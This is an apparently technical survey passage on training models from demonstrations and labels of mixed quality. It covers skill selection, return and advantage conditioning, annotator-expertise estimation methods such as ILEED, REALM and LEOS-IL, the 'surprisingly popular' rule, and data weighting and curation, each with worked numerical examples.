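When people write more about subjects they know, as lawyers do about contract law, pooled data give more weight to competent people even without skill labels. Abreu and colleagues call this *skill selection*. They compare average rewards to derive the condition, mentioned earlier, that a model must meet to outperform both of two specialists, a and b.

Let r_a(x) and r_b(x) be the specialists' average rewards in situation x, and let w_a(x) and w_b(x) be their shares of the records. A model that matches the mixture earns w_a r_a + w_b r_b. Its advantage over specialist a is w_b(r_b − r_a), and its advantage over specialist b is w_a(r_a − r_b). To beat both specialists, the model needs both of these to be positive on average over the test situations. Adding them gives

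E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) (w_a(x) − w_b(x))] > 0.

So the specialist who does better in a situation must, on the whole, also supply more of its records.

Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones correctly, and a doctor does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, both score 60%. If each supplies 80% of the recorded answers in their own field, a model that samples from the mixture scores 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 78%. If each supplies half, the model scores 60%, and if each supplies only 20%, it scores 42%.

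Meeting the condition does not guarantee success. If one person is better at everything and supplies 60% of the records in every field, the condition holds, but the model still does worse than that person. The running example fails the condition because the experts are better but supply only 5% of the records.

Abreu and colleagues tested skill selection with simulated experts who wrote about a network of invented facts, divided into 5,000 topics. Each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, and was more accurate on some topics than others. A setting α controlled how closely experts kept to what they knew. An expert who was right about a fraction s of a topic wrote down each of the topic's facts with probability αs + (1 − α). Experts never wrote about topics they knew nothing about when α was 1, but when α was 0.8 they wrote down 20% of the facts on such topics, and got them wrong.

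At α = 0.8, an expert who knew 1% of the topics perfectly and nothing about the rest would be right in only about 5% of what they wrote. The trained model, a version of GPT-2, became more accurate as α rose. With enough different experts, it answered almost every question correctly even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

Skill selection was probably not the only cause, since the simulated experts also made errors independently of one another, while real people's errors are often correlated. If confident amateurs write most of the text on a subject, pooling will favour them over the experts.

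### Conditioning on outcomes

Many datasets don't record anyone's skill but do record results, such as who won a game or whether a robot finished its task. A *return-conditioned policy* takes the result as an input during training. (The "return" is the total reward from a sequence of decisions.) At use, the user requests a good result and the model predicts what people did when they got one. By Bayes' rule, its policy is

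π(a | x, good result) ∝ π̄(a | x) P(good result | x, a).

How well this works depends on how much luck affects the results. Suppose that in the running example B succeeds 90% of the time, A 50% and C 10%. Requesting success roughly doubles the probability of B, from 0.09 to 0.19, but A still has a probability of 0.76 because most successes in the data followed A. The resulting policy succeeds 55% of the time, up from 44% for the pooled data. With an accurate skill label, the experts' policy would succeed 84% of the time.

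Luck can make the method worse than plain imitation when users request the highest return. Suppose people choose equally often between a safe action that always returns 5 and a gamble that returns 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every return of 10 in the data came from the gamble, so a model asked for a return of 10 will gamble every time and average 1, while copying the data would average 3.

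A developer can instead condition the model on the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than expected in that situation. The expected return in this example is 3, so the safe action has an advantage of +2 and the gamble −2. If the developer knew these averages and labelled each record as positive or negative, asking the model for "positive" would always produce the safe action.

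In practice a developer may have to estimate the advantage from the outcome of a single attempt. Lucky gambles then get positive labels too, but they are rare, and 91% of the positive records show the safe action. Rare disasters are harder to deal with. If the gamble instead paid 6 nine times in ten and otherwise lost 100, nine in ten of its records would still look better than expected, and a policy conditioned on "positive" would choose it 47% of the time, barely less than the 50% in the data.

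Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used advantage labels to train robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. They repeated the following steps:

1. Let the robot attempt the task, record whether it succeeded, and in some attempts have a human expert take over to correct mistakes.
2. Train a second network on all the data to predict how many steps remain until success.
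3. Use these predictions to estimate the advantage of each action, and add the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input.
4. Train the policy on all the data, then run it with the positive label.

Amin and colleagues kept the poor attempts because methods that weight records by quality discard much of the data or give it very little weight. They labelled every human correction as positive, which assumes that experts always correct well. Yet they note that expert operators cannot guarantee consistent quality. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The new attempts and corrections also contributed to these gains, so the results do not measure the effect of the labels alone.

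The same work describes a way to strengthen the label's effect by raising it to a power β:

π(a | x) ∝ π̄(a | x) · [π(a | x, positive) / π̄(a | x)]^β.

At β = 1 this is the ordinary conditioned policy. If "success" replaces "positive" in the running example, B overtakes A once β exceeds about 3.4. Amin and colleagues generally preferred to adjust the threshold for a positive label rather than raise β, because large values can push a robot towards extreme, aggressive movements.

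*ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared robots trained on mixed data with and without such labels. The training data for each of two tasks combined 100 standard demonstrations with 100 that included deliberate mistakes and recoveries. With labels, the success rate rose from 50.0% to 90.0% for stacking bowls and from 3.3% to 56.7% for hanging a key.

Feeding the labels directly into each layer of the part of the network that generates movements worked better than supplying the same labels as text, which reduced success to 70.0% and 40.0% on the two tasks. Text labels based on a different estimate of quality, in the style of Amin and colleagues, gave 50.0% and 26.7%. Each figure comes from 30 attempts, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the gap between labelled and unlabelled training is large on both tasks.

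These labels describe moments within a demonstration rather than the skill of the person giving it, so the model can learn from a clumsy operator's good recovery and learn to avoid the mistake before it. Wang and colleagues' network labels each moment by whether the task has visibly progressed over the previous 50 video frames. On the bowl task it wrongly labelled about a fifth of the good moments negative, and it could easily do the same when an expert pauses to line up a difficult grasp.

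## Estimating who is expert when nobody has recorded it

Most datasets have no skill rating to condition on, like those in chess, or quality score to filter by. But many record who made each decision, even if only as an account number, and a developer can use this to estimate how reliable each person is. Developers usually trust people more when their decisions match predictions from the rest of the data. This works well when people make different mistakes, but it can fail badly when most people make the same one.

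### Weighting people by agreement

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate observers' error rates without knowing any of the right answers. Each observer has a table giving the probability of each report for each true answer. The algorithm starts from a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, then alternates between estimating the tables from the current answers and using the tables to recalculate how probable each answer is for each item. Observers who often disagree with the estimated answers lose influence.

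This requires several people to judge the same item, which is rare in records of decisions. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, adapted the idea to demonstrators who may never face the same situation. Their method, ILEED, treats each person's policy as a blend of one good policy π, shared by everyone, and random choice among K actions:

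πᵢ(a | x) = eᵢ(x) π(a | x) + (1 − eᵢ(x))/K.

The expertise weight eᵢ(x) can vary with the situation, so the same person might get a high weight for washing dishes and a low one for vacuuming. ILEED learns the policy and the weights together by maximum likelihood. If every weight is 1, it reduces to behaviour cloning. ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 test settings across grid worlds, robot control and chess endgames, with an average improvement of 7%.

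Beliaev and colleagues note that several solutions can fit the data equally well, because any policy with some randomness could also be a less expert version of a more decisive one. In the running example, the experts' probabilities of 0.10, 0.88 and 0.02 could come from a weight of 1, or from a weight of 0.94 and a good policy with probabilities of 0.085, 0.915 and 0. This ambiguity is fairly harmless because it doesn't change which action ranks highest.

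### Learning the weights during fine-tuning

REALM, the method of Ghiasvand and colleagues, applies the same blend to language models that choose among K options. Each annotator i has a single weight:

P(label y | question, annotator i) = eᵢ P_θ(y | question) + (1 − eᵢ)/K,

where P_θ is the language model's own prediction. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The language model reads a question and gives a probability to each option.
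2. The formula blends these probabilities with random guessing, using the weight of the annotator who labelled the question.
3. The loss is −log of the blended probability of the label that the annotator gave.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the language model and the annotator's weight together to reduce this loss, usually with larger steps for the weight.

After training, the developer discards the weights and uses the language model alone.

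Differentiating the loss shows how the weights affect learning. Compared with ordinary log loss, each label's influence on the language model is multiplied by

e P_θ(y) / (e P_θ(y) + (1 − e)/K),

which is the estimated probability that the annotator was not guessing. Suppose a question has four options and the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of only 0.05. The label keeps 64% of its usual influence if the annotator's weight is 0.9, but only 2% if the weight is 0.1. The noise-robust losses described earlier discount a surprising record whoever made it, whereas REALM lets a trusted person surprise the model.

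An annotator's weight rises when the model gives their label a probability above 1/K and falls when it gives a lower one. The method works even when each question has only one label, which makes voting impossible, because the model connects each annotator's answers to other people's answers on similar questions.

### How well REALM works

Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated three annotators on five multiple-choice datasets. One was right 90% of the time and the other two 10%. When the annotators' errors were random, the largest model averaged 64.4% accuracy with REALM and 47.1% with ordinary fine-tuning. Training on the true labels gave 70.7%.

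The REALM paper describes the two poor annotators as "near-random", but random guessing among two to five options would be right 20% to 50% of the time. This matters most for PIQA, a dataset of two-option questions about everyday physics. There the poor annotators usually both chose the wrong answer, and most of the training labels were wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 26.3% on PIQA and REALM scored 76.5%. Leaving PIQA out reduces REALM's average advantage from 17 points to 9, which is still large.

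The researchers also used labels from real crowd workers, choosing the workers who agreed most and least with the correct labels so that quality varied widely. REALM did best in all 12 comparisons on three such datasets, beating the strongest alternative by an average of 2.9 points.

In one of these datasets, WikiToxicity, workers labelled comments as toxic, neutral or healthy. The smaller of two models scored 70.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on every worker's label. Taking a majority vote on each comment before training reduced this to 66.6%, because the vote deleted the minority's labels. Dawid and Skene's method gave 69.9% and REALM 73.1%.

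REALM made almost no difference on a fourth dataset, whose labels came from trained raters of similar quality. REALM's accuracy ranged from 0.2 points below the best alternative to 0.4 points above it.

The learned weights ranked the simulated annotators correctly on every dataset. For the annotator who was right 90% of the time, the weight was between 0.81 and 0.99 when there were three or more options, but only 0.28 with two options and two poor colleagues. Agreement is weaker evidence of skill when there are fewer options, because guessers also agree more often. If the model assigns all its probability to one answer, an informed annotator is five times as likely as a guesser to choose it among five options, but only twice as likely among two.

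### Predicting who made each decision

ILEED and REALM assume that mistakes are random, but those of the typical people in the running example are not, because these people mostly choose A. Pan and colleagues' method, LEOS-IL, instead uses the two-policy model described earlier, in which a person's weight e is the share of their decisions that came from the good policy.

LEOS-IL learns by predicting which demonstrator made each decision. Let f be the score of action a in situation x, meaning the probability that the action came from the good policy if both policies were equally likely beforehand. If everyone supplied the same number of records, then

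P(person i | x, a) = [eᵢ f + (1 − eᵢ)(1 − f)] / Σⱼ [eⱼ f + (1 − eⱼ)(1 − f)].

The method works as follows:

1. Give each person a random weight between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Train a network to produce scores f that make the formula predict who made each decision.
3. Set each person's weight to the fraction of their decisions that score above 0.5.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. If everyone ends up with nearly the same weight, start again from new random weights.
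5. Ask an expert to check a few decisions, and reverse all the scores and weights if most of the labels are wrong.

In the running example, with a weight of 1 for experts and 0 for typical people, B scores 0.88/(0.88 + 0.05), or about 0.95. A scores 0.13 and C scores 0.07. The experts' small share of the data does not lower B's score, because the score compares how often each policy chooses an action, not how many records it produced.

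The scores then serve as a reward while a simulated robot practises by trial and error. Pan and colleagues keep retraining the scoring network during practice, treating the robot's own attempts as poor examples.

In the hardest test, each of six demonstrators had a weight between 0.05 and 0.15, so only one decision in ten came from the good policy. Before practice, between 43% and 79% of the decisions that the network labelled good were actually good, depending on the robot. By the end of practice, between 88% and 99.9% were.

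On a four-legged robot, LEOS-IL earned an average reward of 5,932, compared with 1,473 for behaviour cloning and 1,377 for ILEED. An adversarial imitation method trained only on the good decisions earned 5,542. On the other three robots, LEOS-IL fell short of that method but beat every other method trained without information about which decisions were good.

These results show that good behaviour can be recovered even when every demonstrator is mostly poor, but the conditions were favourable. The demonstrators were computer-generated mixtures of exactly two policies, as the method assumes. The robot could practise, which behaviour cloning and ILEED do not allow. The developer also has to know roughly what share of the data is good. When the researchers set this share to 20% instead of the true 10%, the four-legged robot's reward fell from 5,932 to 1,757.

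### Why decisions alone cannot identify the experts

LEOS-IL needs an expert's help because its formula is symmetric. Replacing every e with 1 − e and every f with 1 − f leaves all its predictions unchanged, so it is impossible to tell which of the two policies is the good one, even with unlimited data. In the running example, the reversed scores are 0.87 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.93 for C. A system that maximised them would always choose C, the blunder, because it is the action that most distinguishes typical people from experts.

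Pan and colleagues used five expert checks in their main experiments and found that a single check worked about as well. The network had already separated the two kinds of decision quite accurately, so the expert only had to say which kind was good.

REALM avoids this exact symmetry by assuming that bad answers are random and good ones are not. But that assumption favours the most predictable people, who may be a majority that is consistently wrong.

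Suppose ten annotators answer the same 100 four-option questions. On 50 questions, they all choose the right answer. On the other 50, nine share a misconception and choose the same wrong answer, while the tenth, an expert, chooses the right one. The table compares two ways to fit REALM's formula to these labels.

| | Weight of each of the nine | Expert's weight | Total log loss | Model's accuracy |
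|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model follows the nine | 1 | 0.33 | 124 | 50% |
| Model follows the expert | 0.33 | 1 | 1,118 | 100% |

The reliability model fits the data far better when it follows the nine, so it gives the expert, who is always right, a weight of one third. On the disputed questions, ordinary training would have given the expert's answer a probability of 10%, but the reliability model, which was meant to protect the expert, gives it zero. With only 20 disputed questions, the best fit would treat all ten annotators as reliable and keep the expert's answer at 10%.

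In the running example, REALM's formula gives the experts a weight of zero, just as fitting a separate β for each group did. B's probability is then at most 0.05, down from 0.0915 with ordinary training.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested errors they call "systematic", but these do not include shared misconceptions. Each annotator's wrong answers are a fixed number of places along the list of options from the right one, and this number differs between annotators. With four or five options, the three annotators therefore never give the same wrong answer to the same question.

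If annotators are numbered from zero, the shift wraps one annotator's "errors" around to the right answer on questions with two or three options. This would explain why ordinary fine-tuning scored 75.6% on PIQA with systematic errors but only 26.3% with random ones.

PIQA with random errors is a better test, because each question has only one wrong answer. With one good annotator and two poor ones, the reversed reading fits the labels better than the correct one, with an average loss per label of 0.45 against 0.57. REALM still reached the correct reading, probably because the language model could already answer many of the questions correctly and so started closer to it.

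That advantage has limits. When nine poor annotators outnumbered the good one, the accuracy of a medium-sized model trained with REALM fell from 65.2% to 43.6%, which is worse than guessing. But on OpenBookQA, a science dataset with four options per question, the nine annotators' errors were scattered, and REALM scored 53.2%, compared with 20.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. A model's existing knowledge is also least likely to help with facts that only a few experts know.

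### Outcomes and verified answers

A developer who knows how some decisions turned out can tell much more easily which group is better. Suppose again that B succeeds 90% of the time, A 50% and C 10%. Experts then succeed 84% of the time and typical people 42%, so 20 outcomes from each group would almost always be enough to identify the experts.

Outcomes can be misleading, though, if they capture only part of what the decision was for. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) studies a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The county's model predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from the home, but a child may be at serious risk even if the right response is some other kind of help. And when a report isn't investigated,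 nobody learns what an investigation would have led to.

A developer can also find out who is more reliable by verifying a few answers to questions on which people disagree. In the example with ten annotators, checking one disputed question would show that the nine were wrong about it, but checking any of the 50 undisputed questions would not help because all ten gave the same answer. One check is enough only if all the disputes have the same cause. If people are wrong about one subject and right about another, the developer needs verified answers on each.

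### Agreement among known experts

Agreement is better evidence when the people involved are already known to be skilled. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for cases on which the hotline's workers would agree, although only one worker had assessed each call. They used 46,544 reports from before the county introduced its model, and proceeded as follows:

1. Train a model to predict the workers' decisions, and select the cases where it gives one decision a probability above 95%.
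2. Estimate how each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more, and remove cases where the prediction depends on only a few workers.
3. Train a new model, using the workers' decision as the correct label in the remaining cases and the recorded outcome everywhere else.

The second step is necessary because workers on different shifts receive different kinds of call. A confident prediction might otherwise reflect one person's habits.

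The new model predicted removals from the home about as well as one trained on outcomes alone, and was considerably better at prioritising cases in which investigators confirmed the report or offered the family services. Neither model was trained on the data on confirmed reports or services, so this is good evidence that the workers recognised risks that the main outcome did not capture.

The method still assumes that experts who agree are right, and De-Arteaga and colleagues say nobody can test this from decisions alone. They showed the risk using hospital records and 20 simulated triage workers. They measured accuracy as the probability that a model ranked a patient who needed priority above one who did not, so 0.5 would be chance. A model trained on outcomes scored about 0.80. Adding the decisions the workers agreed on raised this to 0.86 when their errors were inconsistent, but lowered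 it to 0.60 when every worker always refused priority to women.

The method handled less absolute biases. When all the workers wrongly turned away 80% of the women who needed priority, it scored 0.81, because their decisions about women were not predictable enough to count as agreement. However, the method would not help when one expert knows something the others do not, because it is designed to remove cases that depend on one person's judgement.

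### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Prelec and colleagues propose a method for finding a knowledgeable minority without outcomes, verified answers or track records. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people they asked said yes, probably because it is a large and historically important city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. "Yes" was therefore less popular than people had predicted on average, so the rule correctly selects "no".

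The reasoning behind the rule compares two possible worlds. Suppose 60% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People who know these figures but are unsure which world is real will predict that between 60% and 90% will say "yes". If the actual figure is 60%, more people have said "no" than predicted, even though "yes" has a majority in both worlds.

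The rule can also select the answer given by the one expert among the ten annotators. Suppose the other nine expect 95% of people to agree with them, and the expert, who knows that the misconception is common, expects 85% of people to hold it. The average prediction for the wrong answer is 94%, but only 90% choose it. The rule selects the expert's answer because it gets 10% of the votes against a predicted 6%.

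Asking people how confident they are is not a reliable substitute for a record of who is expert. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions that have opposite correct answers but draw identical responses. On both, two thirds of people say yes with a confidence of 2/3, and one third say no with a confidence of 5/6. No rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right, even if everyone reasons perfectly.

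Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people usually predicted a fairly even split.

The results on art show how a majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, so they tend to guess low when unsure, and a vote counts this shared caution once per person. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

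Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule picks the best answer given the available evidence if people reason in an idealised way. It cannot help if nobody has the relevant knowledge or if the evidence is misleading. The main obstacle to using it on training data is that people must make their predictions when they answer. A developer could ask new annotators for predictions, but existing records of chess games, medical decisions or online writing do not contain them.

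## Selecting and weighting data toward expert demonstrations

A developer who has some idea of which decisions are good can delete the weaker records or give the better ones more weight, then train on the new mixture with ordinary behaviour cloning. Unlike skill conditioning, this *curation* doesn't require the user to request a skill level. But it leaves less data to learn from, and the records it removes may contain things the model needed.

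### What to score and what to do with the score

Judgements of quality can come from ratings, outcomes, estimates of each person's expertise, or measurements of the recordings, such as how long a robot operator took. They can apply to a person, a whole episode such as a game or a demonstration, or a single action.

Whether the developer selects by person or by decision matters a good deal. In the running example, experts make about 50 of every 1,000 decisions. If the developer keeps only those, 88% are the best action, B, and the rest are experts' mistakes. A perfect judge of single decisions would keep every B, so the dataset would be larger, at about 92 records, and contain no mistakes. Slightly more than half of those records would come from typical people.

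However, judging single decisions is harder than judging people, and when the wanted decisions are rare, even a small error rate can let in many others. A judge who is right about 90% of the time would keep 82 of the B decisions along with 91 others, so B would make up less than half of the selection.

Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, moved from weighting whole episodes to weighting individual decisions, using records from students and hospital patients. Adding weaker episodes to the training data made the learned policies worse when the method did not account for their quality, and better when it ranked the episodes. A later method turned each episode's rank into separate weights for its decisions and gave extra weight to decisions on which experts and non-experts differed. It outperformed the version that weighted whole episodes.

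Dropping a record is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Intermediate weights are safer when the score is unreliable, because a good record with a poor score still has some influence. Dropping is simpler, and it removes a bad record's influence completely.

### How much weight the experts need

Let w be the experts' share of the total weight. In the running example, a model trained with log loss then gives B a probability of 0.05 + 0.83w and A, the mediocre action, a probability of 0.70 − 0.60w. The two are equal at w = 0.65/1.43, or 45.5%. Experts supply only 5% of the decisions, so reaching that share requires giving each expert decision 15.8 times the weight of a non-expert one. Above that share, a system that always takes the most probable action chooses B. But B's probability at that point is only 0.43, so a system that samples would still choose another action more than half the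 time.

Heavy weights make the result depend on a few records. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a standard formula for the *effective sample size*, roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If a developer gives 50 expert decisions a weight of 15.8 and 950 typical ones a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 225. The 1,000 records then carry only as much statistical information as about 225 equally weighted ones, a loss of more than three quarters.

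| Treatment of 1,000 decisions | Effective sample size | A (mediocre) | B (best) | C (blunder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all, equal weights | 1,000 | 0.670 | 0.0915 | 0.2385 |
| Count each expert decision 15.8 times | 225 | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.145 |
| Keep only experts' decisions | 50 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Keep only B, whoever chose it | 92 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Fifty decisions are plenty for estimating three probabilities in one situation. But if a developer's 50 expert decisions are spread over 50 different chess positions, there is only one for each, and choosing the weights means trading off two kinds of error. Typical people's data introduce *bias* by pulling the model towards what typical people do. Relying on a few expert decisions introduces *variance*, because another few might have looked quite different.

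A simple case shows how to balance them. Suppose experts choose an action with probability p, typical people's probability differs from this by d, and there are n expert decisions and a great many typical ones. To estimate p with the smallest expected squared error, the developer should give the typical data a share of the weight equal to

(v/n) / (d² + v/n), where v = p(1 − p).

For B, the gap d is 0.83, so the typical data should get 13% of the weight when there is one expert decision and only 0.3% when there are 50. Suppose that in an easier situation 88% of experts and 80% of typical people choose the best action. The typical data should then get 77% of the weight when there are five expert decisions, and more than half until there are 17.

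Ordinary data therefore help most where experts and others behave alike or where expert records are very scarce. A single weight for the whole dataset cannot suit both these situations and those where ordinary data help less. One common compromise is to train on the whole dataset first, so that the model learns the basics, and then continue training on only the best records.

### What a weaker demonstration is worth

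Guo and colleagues measured how many weak demonstrations are needed to match one good one. They used two "Better" robot operators and two "Worse" ones, each of whom had recorded 50 demonstrations of each simulated task. In the Square task, the robot fits a square nut over a rod, and in the Can task, it moves a can from one bin to another.

On Square, the researchers used behaviour cloning to train policies on eight dataset sizes, from 12 to 100 demonstrations, with Worse demonstrations making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the data. They trained 12 or 24 policies per combination, 768 in total. They ran every policy from the same 100 starting positions for up to 200 seconds and recorded when it first succeeded, so they could apply any shorter time limit afterwards.

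They fitted a line relating success to the logarithm of dataset size for each kind of dataset. The horizontal distance between two lines shows how many times as many demonstrations one kind needs to match the other. On Square with a 25-second limit, an all-Worse dataset had to be 1.55 times as large as an all-Better one, so about 62 Worse demonstrations matched 40 Better ones. With a 100-second limit the ratio fell to 1.11, which again suggests that speed was the main difference. On Can the ratio fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so speed explained much less of the difference.

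By this measure, weak demonstrations are worth quite a lot. If each one is worth 1/1.55 of a Better demonstration, then 5 Better and 95 Worse ones are together worth about 66 Better ones, and deleting the 95 Worse ones would leave only 5. But Guo and colleagues tested two groups of equal size, so their experiment does not directly show what happens when experts are rare. Their groups were also much more alike than those in the running example, where typical people usually choose a different action from experts instead of doing the same thing more slowly.

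Mixing the groups had a cost of its own. If every demonstration kept the value it has among others of its kind, a dataset with a share p of Worse demonstrations would need to be

k = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/1.55]

times as large as an all-Better one. For a half-and-half dataset that is 1.22. In fact the half-and-half dataset needed 13% more demonstrations than this prediction, with a 95% interval of 6% to 21%. The excess was 13% to 14% at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds, and 9% on Can.

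One possible cause of the excess was the training software, which sampled long demonstrations more often than short ones and so gave more weight to the Worse operators. When the researchers retrained the policies with every demonstration sampled equally often, the excess was still 14%.

With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, policies trained on the all-Worse dataset succeeded 52% of the time. Replacing half of the weak demonstrations with good ones lowered the success rate to 47%. The 95% interval for this drop is 1 to 9 percentage points, and there was no such drop with 24 demonstrations, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

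Inconsistency between operators is a likely cause. Guo and colleagues note that their results fit an earlier explanation, that operators who work at different speeds give the model different actions for the same situation. Something besides skill also mattered, because pooling demonstrations from the two Better operators gave lower success, on average, than training on the same number from either one alone. Pairs of one Better and one Worse operator needed anywhere from about 21% fewer demonstrations than predicted to 32% more. A developer who ranks people only by skill will miss how well their styles combine.

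None of this is a reason to delete weak demonstrations a team already has. Adding Worse demonstrations to an equal number of Better ones raised the success rate at all four dataset sizes tested. At the 25-second limit, adding 40 Worse demonstrations to 40 Better ones helped about as much as adding 18 more Better ones.

Recording new demonstrations costs money because operators have to be paid, and a Worse demonstration on Square took 1.93 times as long to record. Guo and colleagues calculated how low the Worse operators' hourly pay would have to be, relative to the Better operators', for hiring them to save money at the same success rate.

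| Decision on Square | 25-second limit | 100-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Record a new dataset with Worse instead of Better operators | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Add an equal number of Worse demonstrations to existing Better ones | 0.24 | 0.35 |

If experienced operators earn $30 an hour, an all-Worse dataset is cheaper at the 25-second limit only if its operators earn less than about $10 an hour. This calculation counts only the cost of recording time, so including the cost of training operators or resetting the robot between attempts would change the result.

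### Scoring whole demonstrations

Most teams have not rated their operators' skill. Sojib and colleagues propose scoring each demonstration using only the recorded path of the robot's hand. A Fourier transform splits the path into slow and fast oscillations, and the score is the sum of their squared strengths. The developer then removes the demonstrations with the highest scores. Scoring a dataset took about 10 seconds, compared with five or six hours for two existing methods, DemInf and CUPID.

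After removing half the data, the researchers trained policies on eight combinations of dataset, task and input type. Average success rose from 58% without filtering to 74%, compared with 72% when filtering by human quality labels, 71% for DemInf and 53% for CUPID. The gains came mainly from a dataset recorded by 15 non-experts. In one test on that dataset, success rose from 31% to 86%, compared with 71% when filtering by human labels. Filtering made little difference on a dataset with more skilled operators.

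In a second study, five older adults at a retirement facility taught a robot to open a microwave oven, using 15 to 20 demonstrations each. Fine-tuning an existing robot model on all of a person's demonstrations gave an average success rate of 15%. Removing the 40% of demonstrations with the highest scores raised the average to 38%. For one participant, DemInf worked better than the new score (35% against 15%).

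As defined, the score that Sojib and colleagues describe as a measure of smoothness rises with the length of the recording and the hand's distance from the origin of the coordinates, whether the movement is smooth or jerky. By Parseval's theorem, adding up the squared strengths of all the frequencies gives the number of time steps multiplied by the sum of the squared positions. Shuffling the positions into a random order would not change this total.

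The score may work largely because clumsy operators take longer. Sojib and colleagues found that it was a better guide to quality than path length or jerk, but a comparison with duration would be more informative. If the score mainly reflects duration, it will penalise an expert who slows down for a difficult step. It also does not account for whether the task succeeded, so a quick failure can score well.

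### Scoring single actions

A score for a whole demonstration cannot separate a mistake from the recovery that follows it. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, use the moments when operators correct themselves as clues to which actions were mistakes. Many methods estimate the value of a moment by how far the task has progressed, and assume that progress rises steadily throughout a successful attempt. A dropped block then looks like progress, simply because time has passed. The new method, ReTVL, works as follows:

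1. A person marks each moment at which an operator begins to correct a mistake.
2. A value model learns to predict progress from the rest of the recording, and learns that the moments just before and just after a marked one are worth more than the marked moment itself.
3. The method computes how much the predicted value changes during each short sequence of actions.
4. Behaviour cloning weights each sequence by this change. A sequence with an average change gets a weight of 0.5, and one that is two standard deviations below average gets zero.

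Qin and colleagues tested ReTVL on four tasks with a real robot arm. Plain behaviour cloning succeeded in 41% of attempts. Weighting the data with a model of steady progress raised this to 63%, and weighting it with ReTVL raised it to 80%. On actions that people had marked as bad, the progress model's weights averaged 0.54 and ReTVL's averaged 0.11. ReTVL did best on all four tasks, though each method had only 20 attempts per task. The method assumes that every retry follows a mistake and leads to an improvement, which is not true when an operator tries something out or makes a correction that fails.

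*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each action in words rather than with a single number, which can show that an action was poor but not what was wrong with it. Each critique states how far the task has progressed, whether the action was good and how the movement should change. A small language model learns to predict these critiques from situations and actions in the mixed data. The policy then learns from a small expert dataset, both by copying the experts' actions and by choosing actions that would receive the same critiques as the experts' actions.

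The table shows success rates on two of the eight simulated tasks, for policies with the same kind of network.

| Training signal | Pushing two blocks | Closing a box |
|---|---|---|
| Copying expert data only | 34.4% | 54.8% |
| Weights for how expert-like each action looks | 26.0% | 64.8% |
| Critique reduced to a reward | 38.8% | 63.6% |
| Critique reduced to categories | 40.4% | 82.0% |
| Critique in words | 47.2% | 80.4% |

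Keeping several kinds of information helped on both tasks. Using words instead of categories helped on the block task but made no clear difference on the box task.

The developers wrote rules for each task that produced the critiques from measurements such as the distance to an object, so the method depended on people who already knew what good behaviour looked like. When OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the critiques for the box task, the success rate was 55.2%, about the same as when correct critiques were attached to the wrong actions (55.6%). Its judgements of whether an action was good matched those of the rules only 46% of the time.

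Yang and colleagues also selected an "expert" dataset from mixed recordings by keeping only runs of consecutive actions that the rules judged good. On a sweeping task, raising the minimum run from two actions to ten increased the share of truly expert data from 23% to 84% and the success rate of plain behaviour cloning from 53% to 95%. Training with critiques did better than plain cloning under the looser filter, reaching 72%. Under the stricter filter it reached only 88%, so the simpler method was sufficient there.

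### Weighting by advantage

*Advantage weighting* uses outcomes to estimate the advantage of each action, as the advantage labels described earlier do, so it doesn't need marked mistakes or written critiques. It gives better actions exponentially more weight in training instead of labelling them, which means the user doesn't have to request a high-advantage label when using the model.

Tang, He and colleagues (2026), in *AWLS*, rescale the advantages in each batch of training data so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1. The weight is then

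w = exp(β × rescaled advantage),

with β = 3 throughout their experiments. The best action in a batch therefore counts about 20 times as much as the worst. Without rescaling, a batch with widely varying advantages could give nearly all the weight to one record. Rescaling guarantees an effective sample size of at least 46 in a batch of 256.

If a developer applied such weights to log loss in the running example, the model would learn

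π(a) ∝ π̄(a) exp(β × rescaled advantage).

This has the same form as the best policy in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, with β in place of 1/λ. With the success rates assumed earlier (90% for B, 50% for A and 10% for C), the rescaled advantages are 1, 0.5 and 0. At β = 3, the probability of B rises from 0.09 to 0.36, but A's is still 0.59. B becomes the most probable choice when β reaches about 4. At that point, the effective sample size of 1,000 decisions is about 338, compared with 225 when the developer weights people, because this method also gives more weight to typical people's B decisions.

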